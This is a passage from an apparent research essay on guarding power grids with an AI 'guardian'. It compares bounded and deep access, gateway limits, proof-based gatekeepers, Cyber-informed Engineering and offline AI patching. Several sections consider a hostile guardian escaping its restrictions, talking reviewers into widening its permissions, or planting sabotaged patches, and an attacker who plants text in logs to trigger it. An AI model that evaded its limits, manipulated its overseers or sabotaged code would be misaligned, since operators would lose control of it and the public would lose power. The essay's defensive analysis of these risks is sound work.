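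Choosing the safe state is harder. An aircraft's simple controller can keep the wings level, but restoring the substation's link may readmit the intruder. The program could instead disconnect some customers to let the transformer cool, which would keep the intruder out but cause a small blackout. Engineers have to choose between these options in advance for each site, and they may choose wrongly. The program also needs a temperature sensor whose readings the intruder can't falsify.

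Engineers call the general method run-time assurance because it checks a system while it is running rather than trying to prove beforehand that every action will be safe. Thapa and colleagues want researchers to develop "runtime assurance envelopes" that define what an AI may observe, recommend, change or operate on infrastructure, and which fallback states are safe. They note that many such tools are still prototypes or adaptations from ordinary IT. Simplex is well established in physical control, but using it to supervise a utility's guardian AI would be fairly new.

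### Experiments with autonomous defenders

For several years, researchers have been training software to choose containment actions, mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, ran one of the more realistic tests. They built virtual networks with different layouts, automated attackers and simulated users. The defender had to keep the attacker out of the computers while causing as little disruption as possible. The trained agents defended the network more efficiently overall than an agent that followed hand-written rules, and came closest to the performance of human operators. They could also handle networks of different sizes without retraining, which would help a supplier that served 100 different grids.

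*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) also tested local scope, using five agents that each defended one segment of a network and could observe only that segment. Their detectors sometimes raised false alarms or missed attacks, and the agents earned rewards partly for keeping services available to legitimate users. Defence research bodies in the UK, the US and Canada are collaborating on similar work, but their stated aim is fully autonomous defence, which would require far more than a short list of permissions.

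Few of these defenders are ready for real use. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) added three actions to a popular simulator, including isolating a machine and reconnecting it. The paper notes that agents trained in such simulators aren't used in real operations, mainly because real attackers and defenders don't keep to fixed rules or a limited set of actions. That matters less for a bounded guardian, which should have a limited set of actions, but its attackers will still have no such limits. *COHORT* (2026) adds that agents trained by reinforcement learning are opaque and hard to move between environments, and describes language models as a way to ease both problems.

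A language model has also done well at analysing attacks on industrial systems. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent's entry in a 48-hour contest that Dragos ran for more than 1,000 teams. The agent solved 32 of 34 puzzles about malware, network recordings and similar evidence, and briefly led around the seventh hour. It stopped after 24 hours and finished sixth. It reached 10,000 points at a rate of 1,846 an hour, while the top five human teams averaged 1,347.

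The result suggests that an AI could greatly shorten the time it takes to understand an alert. It is much weaker evidence on whether an AI should act on one, because a wrong answer in a puzzle doesn't disconnect anything. People also fetched the puzzles, submitted the answers and gave the agent small hints. The company that developed the agent wrote the paper.

None of these results is a good measure of what happens when an attacker takes control of the guardian. A utility could test this by giving an attacker full control of the guardian in a copy of its network and seeing how much harm the attacker could do with only the permitted actions.

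### Proving that an action is safe

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a more ambitious idea for keeping a powerful AI within limits. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme that is developing tools for proving mathematically that software and control systems are safe. The original plan, published in 2024, centred on a "gatekeeper" system that would let people use a powerful AI through it, with mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA also sought teams to build products with the gatekeeper, for uses such as optimising energy networks.

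This approach appeals to a grid operator because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's 2026 thesis, Ammann says an AI can do the hard search while a small, trusted program checks the result. Nobody would have to trust the AI itself. A rule might limit how much an action can raise the chance of harm compared with doing nothing. For the substation, the guardian might have to prove that cutting the main link would raise the chance of a blackout by no more than one in 10,000.

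The proof would be only as reliable as the mathematical model behind it. If the engineers' model included a backup radio that no longer worked, the guardian could produce a valid proof that a cut was safe when it was actually dangerous. The programme plans to look for such errors by checking live observations against the model.

ARIA has since changed direction. In November 2025 it stopped a phase that would have put £18 million into specialised machine learning, because newer general-purpose models seemed likely to gain the same abilities. ARIA (2025) reports that the programme's director had thought he would more likely than not select no team. The agency moved the money to its mathematical tools. It also cancelled a planned second call for applications to physical systems and made cybersecurity its initial focus, although first-phase projects will run to completion. Ammann adds that international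 agreement to use gatekeepers now looks less likely to come in time.

The programme ends in late 2027. Its tools may well help to verify a gateway, which is a small program with a clear job. Proving that a guardian's actions are safe for a whole grid is much harder, and utilities shouldn't plan on having such a proof soon.

### Provoking the guardian

An attacker who knows how the guardian works might try to make it do the damage. If it cuts a link whenever it detects signs of an intrusion, the attacker only has to fake those signs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call a similar trick a "confused deputy", in which somebody with few privileges manipulates a more privileged agent into acting for them. For example, an intruder could plant text in a log to make the guardian treat the control room's address as hostile.

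The limits reduce what the attacker gains from this. The gateway won't block the control room's address even if the guardian requests it, and it won't let the guardian cut the main link for more than half an hour a day. An attacker could still provoke a cut at 1 a.m., wait for it to expire at 1:30 and then attack in earnest, knowing that the guardian couldn't cut the link again by itself. But the first cut also wakes the engineer, who needs 20 minutes to take over and so could approve another cut by the time the first one expires.

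False alarms can use up the daily limit even when there is no attack. The guardian described earlier, which waited for a second source to confirm each alarm, still had one false alarm a day. If it cut the main link each time, it would often have no cut left for a real attack. The operators should therefore require much stronger evidence for cutting the main link than for ending a vendor's session. This will make the guardian miss some real attacks, which is a weakness of bounded access.

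### Many safe actions at once

An action that is harmless at one substation may be dangerous at thousands. If each of the 100 operators has 50 substations, a hostile guardian could cut 5,000 main links at once.

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003, which affected about 50 million people, shows how this might go wrong. An alarm system in an Ohio control room had failed, so for over an hour operators didn't realise their grid was in trouble as lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Then a relay on a major line registered a heavy overload as a fault and tripped the line, which pushed more power onto its neighbours. Other relays did the same, all following their settings, and within minutes the failure had spread across several states and into Canada. Local devices that act separately are therefore risky when operators can't see the state of the grid, and a hostile guardian could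 hide it from them on purpose.

One answer is to cap how many substations can lose their main link at once. A separate counter in each control room could limit this to two of its 50 substations, so an attacker would have to capture the counters as well as the guardian. That still leaves 200 substations across all the operators, which together supply up to 24,000 megawatts. Simulations should show whether the grid could manage safely on backup radio for half an hour, and the operators should tighten the cap if it couldn't.

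The cap also restrains the guardian during a real attack. If an intruder has reached ten of an operator's substations, the guardian can isolate only two without an engineer's approval. Cutting the link between the office network and the control network is often better. This stops an intruder who is still in the office network from reaching any of the 50 substations, and staff in the control room can still see all of them.

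### Attacks that the list doesn't cover

Containment actions work against many new attacks because they depend on the intruder's route rather than on the malware. Malware that needs a network connection is useless to its owner once that connection is cut. The models in Booz Allen's test kept changing their methods, but they still had to send commands over a network.

The list is much less useful against dormant code already in a relay. It also fails if the intruder uses a route the engineers forgot, such as a modem a contractor installed years ago. The guardian could warn staff about both, and engineers could add an action for the modem afterwards, but adding it then would not help the first victim.

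A guardian with deep access would stop some of these attacks, so the operators have to decide how many missed attacks they can accept. On the earlier invented figures, they lose an average of 0.2 grids a year with a shared deep-access guardian, including grids lost through its own failures. A bounded guardian that never took down a grid would match that if it stopped 80 percent of attacks (100 × 1% × 20% = 0.2). If it stopped only 70 percent, the operators would lose an average of 0.3 grids a year. They should still prefer the bounded guardian if losing all 100 grids together is more than 200 times as bad as losing one (0.1 + 0.001 × 200 = 0.3).

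### Getting round the limits

A capable guardian might break out of its restrictions, much as GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's simulated company network.

The gateway is a smaller target than a company network. It runs one short program that accepts a few kinds of request, and engineers can try to prove that the program does nothing else. DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested this approach in its HACMS programme. In one test, professional attackers were given control of part of an unmanned helicopter's computer system and couldn't take over the rest. That is encouraging, but the attackers were people working several years ago. A proof about software also doesn't cover a flaw in the chip or a technician who connects the wrong cable. Breakers and relay settings should therefore be physically out of the guardian's reach, so that a guardian that captures the gateway gains control of only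 the links that the gateway can cut.

The guardian might find it easier to persuade people to widen its limits. After an attack that it couldn't stop, it could truthfully report that one more permission would have been enough. Permissions can also grow gradually without any scheming by the guardian. The operators could require a waiting period before any change, and approval from people who don't work with the guardian every day and who rely on evidence from other sources. These rules would probably help with the guardians that utilities could buy soon, but they offer less protection against a hypothetical superintelligent guardian, which might persuade the reviewers too.

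The operators can at least test the limits before relying on them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly checking whether an agent can bypass its safeguards, including human approval. Grid operators could let the most capable model available attack a copy of the gateway, and repeat the test whenever a stronger model appears. If a model gets through, the operators should disconnect the guardian from the real gateway and limit it to monitoring until engineers have fixed the flaw.

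## Redesigning infrastructure so that less of it needs guarding

How much access a protective AI needs depends on how much harm an intruder could do without it, and engineers can reduce that harm. They can build equipment that no command can destroy and use AI offline to repair software flaws before anyone exploits them. No AI has to be connected to the running grid to stop the attacks that these measures already prevent.

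### Putting the worst outcomes out of digital reach

Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government research centre, promotes Cyber-informed Engineering, in which engineers limit what a cyberattack could do while they are still designing a plant. Its best-known method is Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE). INL's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* describes the aim as identifying the most essential functions and then selectively reducing or eliminating the digital pathways an attacker could use against them.

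*CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) tells the team to start by assuming that the attacker is already inside, has every password, understands the equipment and has plenty of resources. The team then works through four phases. Suppose one of the 100 operators also owns a power station with a large steam turbine.

1. *Consequence prioritisation.* The team lists events that would cripple the company and drops any that a cyberattack couldn't cause. It scores the rest 0, 1, 3 or 5 on criteria such as the area affected, the length of the outage, safety and cost. A turbine that spins too fast can break apart and kill people nearby, and a replacement may take more than a year. It would probably score 5 on everything except area.
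2. *System-of-systems analysis.* The team maps what the turbine depends on, such as the controller that adjusts the steam valves, the electronic overspeed trip, the workstation that programs both, and the vendor's remote connection. It looks for "unverified trust", which means anything the company relies on without having checked it.
3. *Consequence-based targeting.* The team plans the attack as an adversary would. The attacker takes over the workstation, disables the electronic trip, holds the steam valves open and then disconnects the generator from the grid. Without an electrical load to hold it back, the turbine can reach a dangerous speed within seconds. The team also lists what the attacker would have to obtain first, such as valve drawings, because a theft of those could serve as an early warning.
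4. *Mitigations and protections.* The team looks for a protection, which makes the event impossible by cyber means. If it can't find one, it settles for mitigations, which help staff detect an attack, respond to it or recover.

An old mechanical device provides the protection here. A bolt sits in the turbine's shaft, and a spring holds it in place. As the shaft turns, the bolt pulls outwards with a force

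*F = m r ω²*

where m is the bolt's mass, r is its distance from the centre of the shaft and ω is the speed of rotation. At 110 percent of normal speed the force is 1.21 times its normal value, and engineers choose a spring that gives way at about that point. The bolt moves out and strikes a lever, which releases the oil pressure that holds the emergency steam valves open. The valves then shut, whatever the software commands. Freeman and colleagues give a simpler example, a float switch that cuts the power to a pump when a tank is full.

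The bolt works equally well against a stolen password, an unknown software flaw and a guardian that has turned hostile. But it doesn't keep the power on, because a tripped turbine supplies no electricity, and an attacker could trip many on purpose. Still, the operator can usually restart an undamaged turbine within hours or days, so the bolt greatly shortens a loss that would otherwise last more than a year. The earlier comparisons between guardians depended heavily on how bad it would be to lose all 100 grids at once. Protecting equipment from destruction makes that loss less severe, whoever causes it.

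CCE also gives the operators a reason to be wary of a shared guardian. Freeman and colleagues advise teams to look for technology that a company uses everywhere. In their example, one vendor supplies all of a utility's remote terminal units, the substation computers that pass on readings and commands. An attacker who reached them through the maintenance software could disable more units than the staff could repair. A guardian with deep access to 100 grids would raise the same concern on a larger scale.

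The case for CCE rests much more on engineering logic than on results. Tony Turner, founder of Opswright, told Industrial Cyber in *Harnessing power of CIE, CCE methodologies to build resilience* that there is little public information on whether these efforts have succeeded at utilities, though he believes they are producing results. Idaho National Laboratory leads projects itself for organisations that are highly critical to national security, according to its *Tier 1 Engagement Expectations* (2021). Many of the 100 operators would therefore have to apply the method on their own or hire someone to do it.

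Peterson (2021), who writes about control system security, likes much of the method but was disappointed that it isn't primarily about reducing consequences. Its promoters had argued for more than two years that a highly skilled attacker will get administrative access whatever the defender does. If they are right, a company with little money should probably spend it on bolts and float switches before paying for a detailed study of how the attacker gets in.

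### Whether defenders can keep up

Micah Steffenson, who manages INL's research on cyber-enabled sabotage, thinks that AI has made redesign urgent. *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* argues that for three decades defenders have caught up each time attackers found a new technique, because the gap was always small enough to close. Anthropic's Mythos model has since found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and AI can give many more people skills that once required a state's resources. Steffenson concludes that trying to out-fight attackers inside the digital domain "has a ceiling", and that operators should reduce what attackers can reach.

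He doesn't want operators to disconnect everything, and he considers ordinary cyber defence necessary. He also argues that redesign is becoming more cost-competitive, because it is a one-time investment while the cost of tools, analysts and monitoring keeps rising.

Steffenson works for the laboratory that developed the method he recommends, and his essay gives no cost figures. His evidence for a ceiling is also incomplete. The number of flaws Mythos found indicates how much there is to repair, but defenders received the model first. Whether they fall behind depends on how quickly they can repair what it finds.

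The case for redesign holds even if there is no ceiling on how well an operator can defend infrastructure. An operator that stops 99 out of 100 intruders still lets one through, and a mechanical trip may limit the damage to a few hours of disruption instead of a destroyed turbine.

### Finding and repairing flaws offline

Several large programmes now use AI offline to find software flaws and draft repairs, but they have found far more flaws than anyone has repaired.

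Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to Mythos. It started in April 2026 with about 50 partners, and Anthropic invited about 150 more in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic reported in May that the project had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in its first few weeks. The company also uses its models to search for flaws in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and which much commercial software contains, and it publishes a running count of those flaws (Anthropic, 2026).

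OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which gives approved defenders access to its cyber models. In September the company committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, with priority for operators of essential services such as water and electricity. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) also describes meetings with utilities and other defenders. Participants in the second utility meeting came from 40 states and the District of Columbia and together serve more than half the US population. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities free use of its models, and some teams developed and checked repairs while the water kept running. The announcement doesn't give the number of flaws that utilities have found or repaired.

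Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures from an automated search of Linux, an operating system that also runs on a lot of industrial equipment. The October search cost about $1.2 million, found 948 flaws that would give an ordinary user full control of a machine, and drafted a patch for each one.

In its AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA tested AI systems, built by teams, that searched open-source programs for flaws and repaired them without human help. DARPA had planted most of the flaws, so it could check how many of those each system missed.

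| Programme | Flaws found | Flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing's search of open-source software, to 2 November 2026 | 37,966 candidates, of which outside firms checked 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 | 629 |
| OpenAI's search of Linux, October 2026 | 948 | 61 after ten days |
| Mozilla's search of its Firefox browser with Mythos, 2026 | 271 | 271 |
| AI Cyber Challenge final, August 2025 | 54 planted, 18 real | 43 planted, with 11 patches for real ones |

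Mozilla did so well partly because it was repairing its own program. Anthropic can only report an open-source flaw to the people who maintain the software. Many of them are volunteers, and some have asked it to slow down. By November it had reported 5,087 flaws, of which 629 had been patched, up from 421 in September. At that rate, about 100 patches a month, the remaining 4,458 would take about three and a half years to clear, even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

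The backlog may be less dangerous than it looks. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude, Anthropic's AI, and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3 percent those ratings. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports, analysed 34 and found that 19 weren't security flaws.

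The number of repairs is also in dispute. Garrity counted 217 repairs in Anthropic's public ledger in November, about a third of the number on the company's dashboard. He works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but the security expert Bruce Schneier also distrusts the data. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objects that Anthropic has withheld the details outsiders would need to check its claims. Even by the higher figure, seven out of eight reported flaws have no patch.

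Offline repair has had some clearer successes. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that Poland's cyber response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik router software. MikroTik released fixes, and the Polish team confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks it had observed. This is a better example for the 100 operators than the open-source backlog, because the companies that make relays and control-room software can search and repair their own code.

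Repairing flaws may also deprive attackers of them, because the supply does not seem to be endless. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the developers of OpenSSH, a program for remote logins, have seen several cases where AI found a flaw and another researcher then found the same one independently. An attacker with a similar AI would probably find many of the flaws that defenders had already repaired. This advantage disappears if the attacker's AI is much better than the defenders'.

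### Old equipment and late patches

A security fix protects a grid only after somebody installs it. By November 2026, Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes that year, or over 460 a month, compared with around 100 a month in 2025. An operator that can restart its control computers only during planned outages can't keep up with that pace.

A published patch can put an operator that is slow to install it in more danger, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Google has found at least one operation that uses AI to turn a new patch into a working attack without human help, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). If such an attack is ready a day after the patch, an operator that waits 90 days for an outage to install the patch is exposed for 89 of them.

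Offline AI can help operators choose what to repair first. According to Hackaday, only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws given an official identifier in 2026 reached the US government's list of flaws known to have been exploited. An AI with a diagram of the operator's network could work out which of the month's flaws an intruder could reach. Staff could then block the route with a firewall rule until the next outage, when the flaws can be repaired.

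Some weaknesses can't be patched. The equipment that carried out Industroyer's commands in Kyiv was working as designed, so an AI would have found no programming mistake to correct. An operator has to replace such equipment or put a device in front of it that checks who sent each command. Many of the operator's relays may have another ten years of service left, and mechanical limits are especially useful in the meantime because they work on old equipment too.

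### Who pays

Suppose, using invented figures, that a redesign costs one operator $20 million and cuts its yearly chance of a crippling outage from 1 percent to 0.3 percent. If the outage would cost society $1 billion, the redesign saves $7 million a year on average and pays for itself in about three years. But most of that $1 billion falls on customers and neighbouring businesses. If the operator itself would lose only $50 million, it saves $350,000 a year on average and needs 57 years to recover the cost. A company in this position has little financial reason to act, even though the investment is clearly worthwhile for society as a whole.

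Steffenson similarly complains that digital integration is cheap and profitable, while the value of resilience is almost impossible to measure until a disaster. Someone other than the company therefore has to pay for resilience or make the company pay. In the United States, state commissions decide what many utilities may charge, so they can allow a utility to recover the cost of resilience through its prices. INL wrote its *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE) Guide for States* for these commissions and state energy offices. It covers energy planning and grants.

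OpenAI's $1 billion pays for access to the company's own models and help using them, which makes flaws cheaper to find. But the operator still has to pay for new relays and the crews that install them.

### Sabotage, insiders and functions that need computers

Redesigning infrastructure to resist cyberattacks does little to protect it from someone with a rifle. In 2013, gunmen shot and damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. An AI with deep access to the grid wouldn't have prevented the shooting either, although it might have helped to reroute power.

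An insider can also defeat a mechanical protection, for example by jamming the overspeed bolt during maintenance. CCE is meant only to prevent anyone from causing the event by cyber means alone. That still helps considerably, because an attacker who wanted to sabotage turbines at 100 power stations would need an insider at each one. Regular tests of the bolt would probably expose many of these saboteurs before the attack.

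A more serious limit is that parts of a modern grid can't work without computers. Generation has to match demand from second to second across a whole region, which is too much for people to do by telephone. Solar plants and batteries connect through inverters, whose software shapes the current they deliver. Designers are also adding to this dependence. According to Idaho National Laboratory, nuclear companies are designing their next reactors with fully integrated digital systems to automate more of the work.

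Engineers can still put physical limits around some of these functions. A fuse doesn't depend on the inverter's software, and a relay that measures frequency locally can disconnect customers before a shortage of power damages generators. But no mechanical device can tell whether a command to reduce output by 5 percent came from the control room or from an intruder. Where a protection is impossible or undesirable, as Freeman and colleagues accept it sometimes is, they rely on detection, response and recovery, which is roughly what a guardian does.

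### The software update as a way in

An offline guardian has no connection to the grid, but the patches it writes are installed there. If one AI wrote the patches for every relay at the 100 operators, it would have something close to deep access, with a delay. It couldn't react to events or change its plan, but it could leave code in the relays that would open every breaker on a chosen date.

Attackers used this path against SolarWinds' customers, and smaller cases keep appearing. In 2026, intruders used a stolen publishing credential to release infected versions of a software package from the company Jscrambler, according to The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026). Two releases of an official Microsoft package for building AI agents also contained a password-stealing program.

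Human review is the obvious defence. In OpenAI's Defense Factory, AI agents draft patches, and engineers review and test them before adding them to the program, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026). If reviewers caught 90 percent of sabotaged repairs, a hostile guardian that tried once would have a 10 percent chance of success. If it tried 20 times, at least one sabotaged repair would probably get through (1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88 percent), but reviewers would almost certainly catch several others. They would have to stop using the guardian after catching the first sabotaged repair, which is difficult if the sabotage looks like an ordinary programming mistake.

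The large number of patches also puts pressure on reviewers. Help Net Security reports that Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, now lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished reviewing and testing them. Installing a patch that early might be reasonable for a web server under attack, but a grid operator shouldn't do it for a protective relay.

Even a perfect review covers only the source code, the text that programmers read. A computer then translates it into the file that runs on the equipment, and the SolarWinds intruders added their backdoor during that step. Reproducible builds address this by removing anything that varies between translations, such as timestamps, so that the same source always produces an identical file. Several organisations can then build the file separately and compare the results. If the supplier's file differs from the others,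 nobody installs it. The 100 operators could share this work, though relay manufacturers would have to let outsiders build their software, and many keep their source code secret.

A formal proof can detect sabotage that reproducible builds miss because it is already in the source, provided the sabotage breaks a rule that somebody has written down. Engineers might require a proof that the repaired relay still opens its breaker whenever the current stays above a set level for a set time, and that no date or hidden message changes this. The guardian could write the proof itself, as in ARIA's programme, but such proofs have taken a lot of work. Researchers spent roughly 20 person-years developing seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines, and proving it correct. AI may reduce that work, but the proof still wouldn't cover rules that the engineers forgot.

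For the most important relays, the operators could use all three methods and then install the update at a few substations before the rest. Each step delays the repair, which gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw. That delay is easier to accept where a mechanical limit already prevents the worst outcome.

### How much guarding remains

On the earlier invented figures, the 100 operators lose an average of one grid a year without a guardian and 0.2 with a shared guardian that has deep access. If redesign defeats 70 percent of crippling attacks, or reduces them to short outages, the operators lose 0.3 grids a year with no guardian. If they add a monitoring-only guardian whose warnings help staff stop 60 percent of the remaining attacks, they lose 0.12 (0.3 × 0.4). That is better than deep access without redesign, and the guardian can't send a command that takes down all the grids. With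 the same monitoring, redesign would have to defeat only half the attacks to match deep access (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2).

Nobody has measured what share of attacks redesign would defeat, and it may be well below 70 percent on a grid that relies heavily on inverters. Redesign would also take years, because crews can refit a turbine or a substation only when it is out of service.

Redesign also reduces the benefit of deep access. Without redesign, a guardian with deep access that stops 90 percent of attacks saves 0.3 more grids a year than one whose warnings stop 60 percent. After redesign the difference falls to 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3), while the guardian's own failures may still bring down 0.1 grids a year. Deep access is then slightly worse even on average, unless the new physical limits also contain the guardian's failures. If they contain 70 percent of them, the loss falls to 0.03 grids a year and deep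 access is better on average again, though it still carries some risk of losing every grid at once.

Most of the remaining attacks would cause outages without destroying equipment, steal data, or interfere with functions that only computers can perform. Staff can deal with many of these if warned in time. Freeman and colleagues describe a Ukrainian power company that detected intruders in its office network months before the attacks of December 2015. The company failed to remove them completely, but its efforts may have disrupted them enough to spare it from the attack. When intruders move too fast for people to respond, a guardian could still use a few containment powers, and its mistakes would do less harm on a grid whose turbines and transformers have built-in protection.

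## Whether restricting the guardian's access defeats its purpose

Restricting a guardian's access usually weakens it but rarely makes it useless. The engineers' conclusion that separation is self-defeating follows only if operators must choose between giving the guardian full authority and giving it none. A guardian that can only cut connections still stops some attacks, and the power stays on when the guardian fails.

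### Two kinds of dependence

The self-defeat argument gets much of its force from conflating two kinds of dependence. The grid is functionally dependent on the guardian if it stops when the guardian does, and protectively dependent if it keeps running but is undefended. The worry in premise 2, that a failure of the guardian becomes a failure of the infrastructure, is mainly about functional dependence. But under the conclusion, separation fails if any protective dependence remains, and some always will, because losing a guardian that protects the operators means losing some protection.

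People accept that a building depends on its sprinklers for fire protection, but they would object if it collapsed whenever someone turned off the water.

Limiting a guardian's access can keep infrastructure from depending on it to function, even if the infrastructure still depends on it for protection. CrowdStrike's product only defended computers, but part of it ran in the kernel, so the computers also depended on it to function. A guardian that reads grid data through a one-way data diode can fail completely without affecting any breakers.

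A guardian with few permissions can still disrupt the system if it fails. Suppose every remote login needs the guardian's approval. If the guardian stops replying, the system must either refuse every login (failing closed) or accept every valid password (failing open). Failing closed could lock out an engineer who needs to restore a substation, while failing open helps an attacker who has taken the guardian offline. Operators can set different rules for different users, so that vendors have to wait but control-room staff can still log in with a hardware key. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to plan how they would bypass or replace an AI system that fails.

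### Disabling the guardian and striking at once

The self-defeat argument is stronger when it accounts for attackers choosing when to strike. If they disable the guardian and attack within minutes, the operators lose protection and then service almost immediately, and it makes no difference to customers whether the operators depended on the guardian for protection or for service. Ransomware gangs already do something similar on office networks, where they often shut down security software before encrypting files.

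The danger of a guardian outage depends on whether the outage and the attack have the same cause. Suppose an operator has a 1 percent chance of a crippling attack each year. If its guardian breaks down by accident for one day, the chance of a crippling attack that day is about 1 in 36,500. But if an attacker caused the breakdown, an attack that day is almost certain.

Governments now plan for attackers patient enough to do this. In May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify, a planning programme for infrastructure operators that assumes attackers will already have access to the control network in a crisis, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift* reports that China and Russia have both invested in long-term access to Western grids. The joint *Advice for isolating vital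 systems* (2026), which New Zealand's cybersecurity centre also published, warns that state-sponsored groups routinely position themselves in advance for disruptive attacks.

But even if the attacker is persistent, the argument that losing protection soon means losing service holds only if the guardian was providing nearly all the protection. Disabling the guardian leaves an operator where it would be without one, with its firewalls, relays, staff and mechanical trips still in place. If the attacker then needs two days to do harm, staff have two days to notice that the guardian is down. If every turbine has an overspeed bolt, the attack may cause an outage of hours instead of a year.

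Operators can also make disabling the guardian risky for attackers. Suppose the guardian sends the gateway a signed message every ten seconds. If six in a row fail to arrive, the gateway ends all vendor sessions, cuts the link between the office and control networks for an hour, and alerts an engineer. Attackers who shut down the guardian from the office network would cut off their own route to the control network. This wouldn't stop intruders who are already past that link. Duncan Greatwood, who runs Xage Security, made the same point about CISA's programme, telling Infosecurity Magazine that isolation is not enough without control inside the network. The rule also wouldn't help if attackers took control of the guardian and kept sending its messages.

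Deep access doesn't stop attackers from disabling a guardian, and if they capture it, they can use its access to skip the rest of the attack. A guardian with copies running in every substation would be harder to disable, but each copy gives attackers another place to try to take it over.

The argument is much stronger if the attacker is a hypothetical superintelligence, because every defence run by people might then be weak. Losing the guardian could quickly lead to losing the grid, so protective dependence would be nearly as dangerous as functional dependence. Restricting the guardian would still limit the harm it could do itself, but people would give up far more protection.

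### Comparing the designs

The example of the 100 operators shows roughly how much protection they lose by restricting a guardian's access. All the figures are invented. Suppose a guardian that only monitors stops half of all attacks (a more cautious figure than the 60 percent used earlier), a bounded one stops 70 percent, and one with deep access stops 90 percent. The bounded and deep-access guardians each have a 0.1 percent chance per year of failing everywhere or turning hostile.

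If the guardian with deep access turns hostile, all 100 grids go down. A hostile guardian with restricted access could still cut links at all 100 operators, but suppose it could cripple at most five, the ones already in trouble from storms or other faults.

| Design | Separate attacks, 1% a year on each operator: grids lost per year | One attack on all 100, 1% a year: yearly chance of losing every grid |
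|---|---|---|
| No guardian | 1 (100 × 1%) | 1% |
| Monitoring only | 0.5 (1 × 50%) | 0.5% (1% × 50%) |
| Bounded | about 0.3 (1 × 30% + 0.1% × 5) | 0.3% (1% × 30%) |
| Deep | 0.2 (1 × 10% + 0.1% × 100) | 0.2% (1% × 10% + 0.1%) |

Every guardian is better than none. With bounded rather than deep access, the operators lose about one more grid to separate attacks every ten years, but the yearly chance of losing all 100 together falls from 1 in 1,000 to practically zero.

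A single attack on everyone changes the comparison. Assume that the guardian either stops it everywhere or fails everywhere. Deep access then gives a lower chance of total loss than bounded access only if

*f < a × (d − b)*

where f is the yearly chance that the deep-access guardian itself fails and takes down every grid, a is the yearly chance of the attack, and d and b are the shares of such attacks that deep and bounded access would stop. With the figures above, f has to be below 0.2 percent (1% × (90% − 70%)). The assumed 0.1 percent meets that condition, so deep access is better here.

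The threshold moves a lot when the assumptions change. If an attack on all 100 has only a 0.1 percent chance each year, deep access is better only if the guardian's own failure rate is below 0.02 percent. If engineers improve the permission list until it stops 85 percent of attacks, the limit is 0.05 percent. But a very capable AI might find routes that the list doesn't cover. If the bounded guardian then stopped only 40 percent of attacks, deep access would be better with any failure rate below 0.5 percent.

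If half of all attackers can disable the guardian before they strike, whichever design the operators choose, the bounded guardian stops 35 percent of attacks and the one with deep access stops 45 percent. Against separate attacks, the operators lose about 0.65 grids a year with either design, because deep access reduces losses from attacks to 0.55 but adds 0.1 through the guardian's own failures. Extra powers don't help while the guardian is disabled, so the possibility of disabling it weakens the case for deep access as well as the case for restrictions.

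### What happens to the staff

These comparisons assume that staff stay as good at defending the grid as they were before they had the guardian. If they don't, an operator that loses its guardian is worse off than if it had never had one, and the self-defeat argument becomes much stronger.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes over the ordinary work that keeps people in practice, then leaves them to handle the emergencies. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that AI agents similarly erode the skills people need to oversee them.

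The most direct evidence comes from a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI aid for spotting growths during colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that in the three months before the aid arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 procedures they did without it. The study had no randomised comparison group, so a change in patients or the time of year may explain part of the fall.

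A later study found no such effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used an AI aid. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of procedures before using the aid and 27.2 percent after they stopped. For inexperienced doctors, the figure rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent. Neither change was statistically significant.

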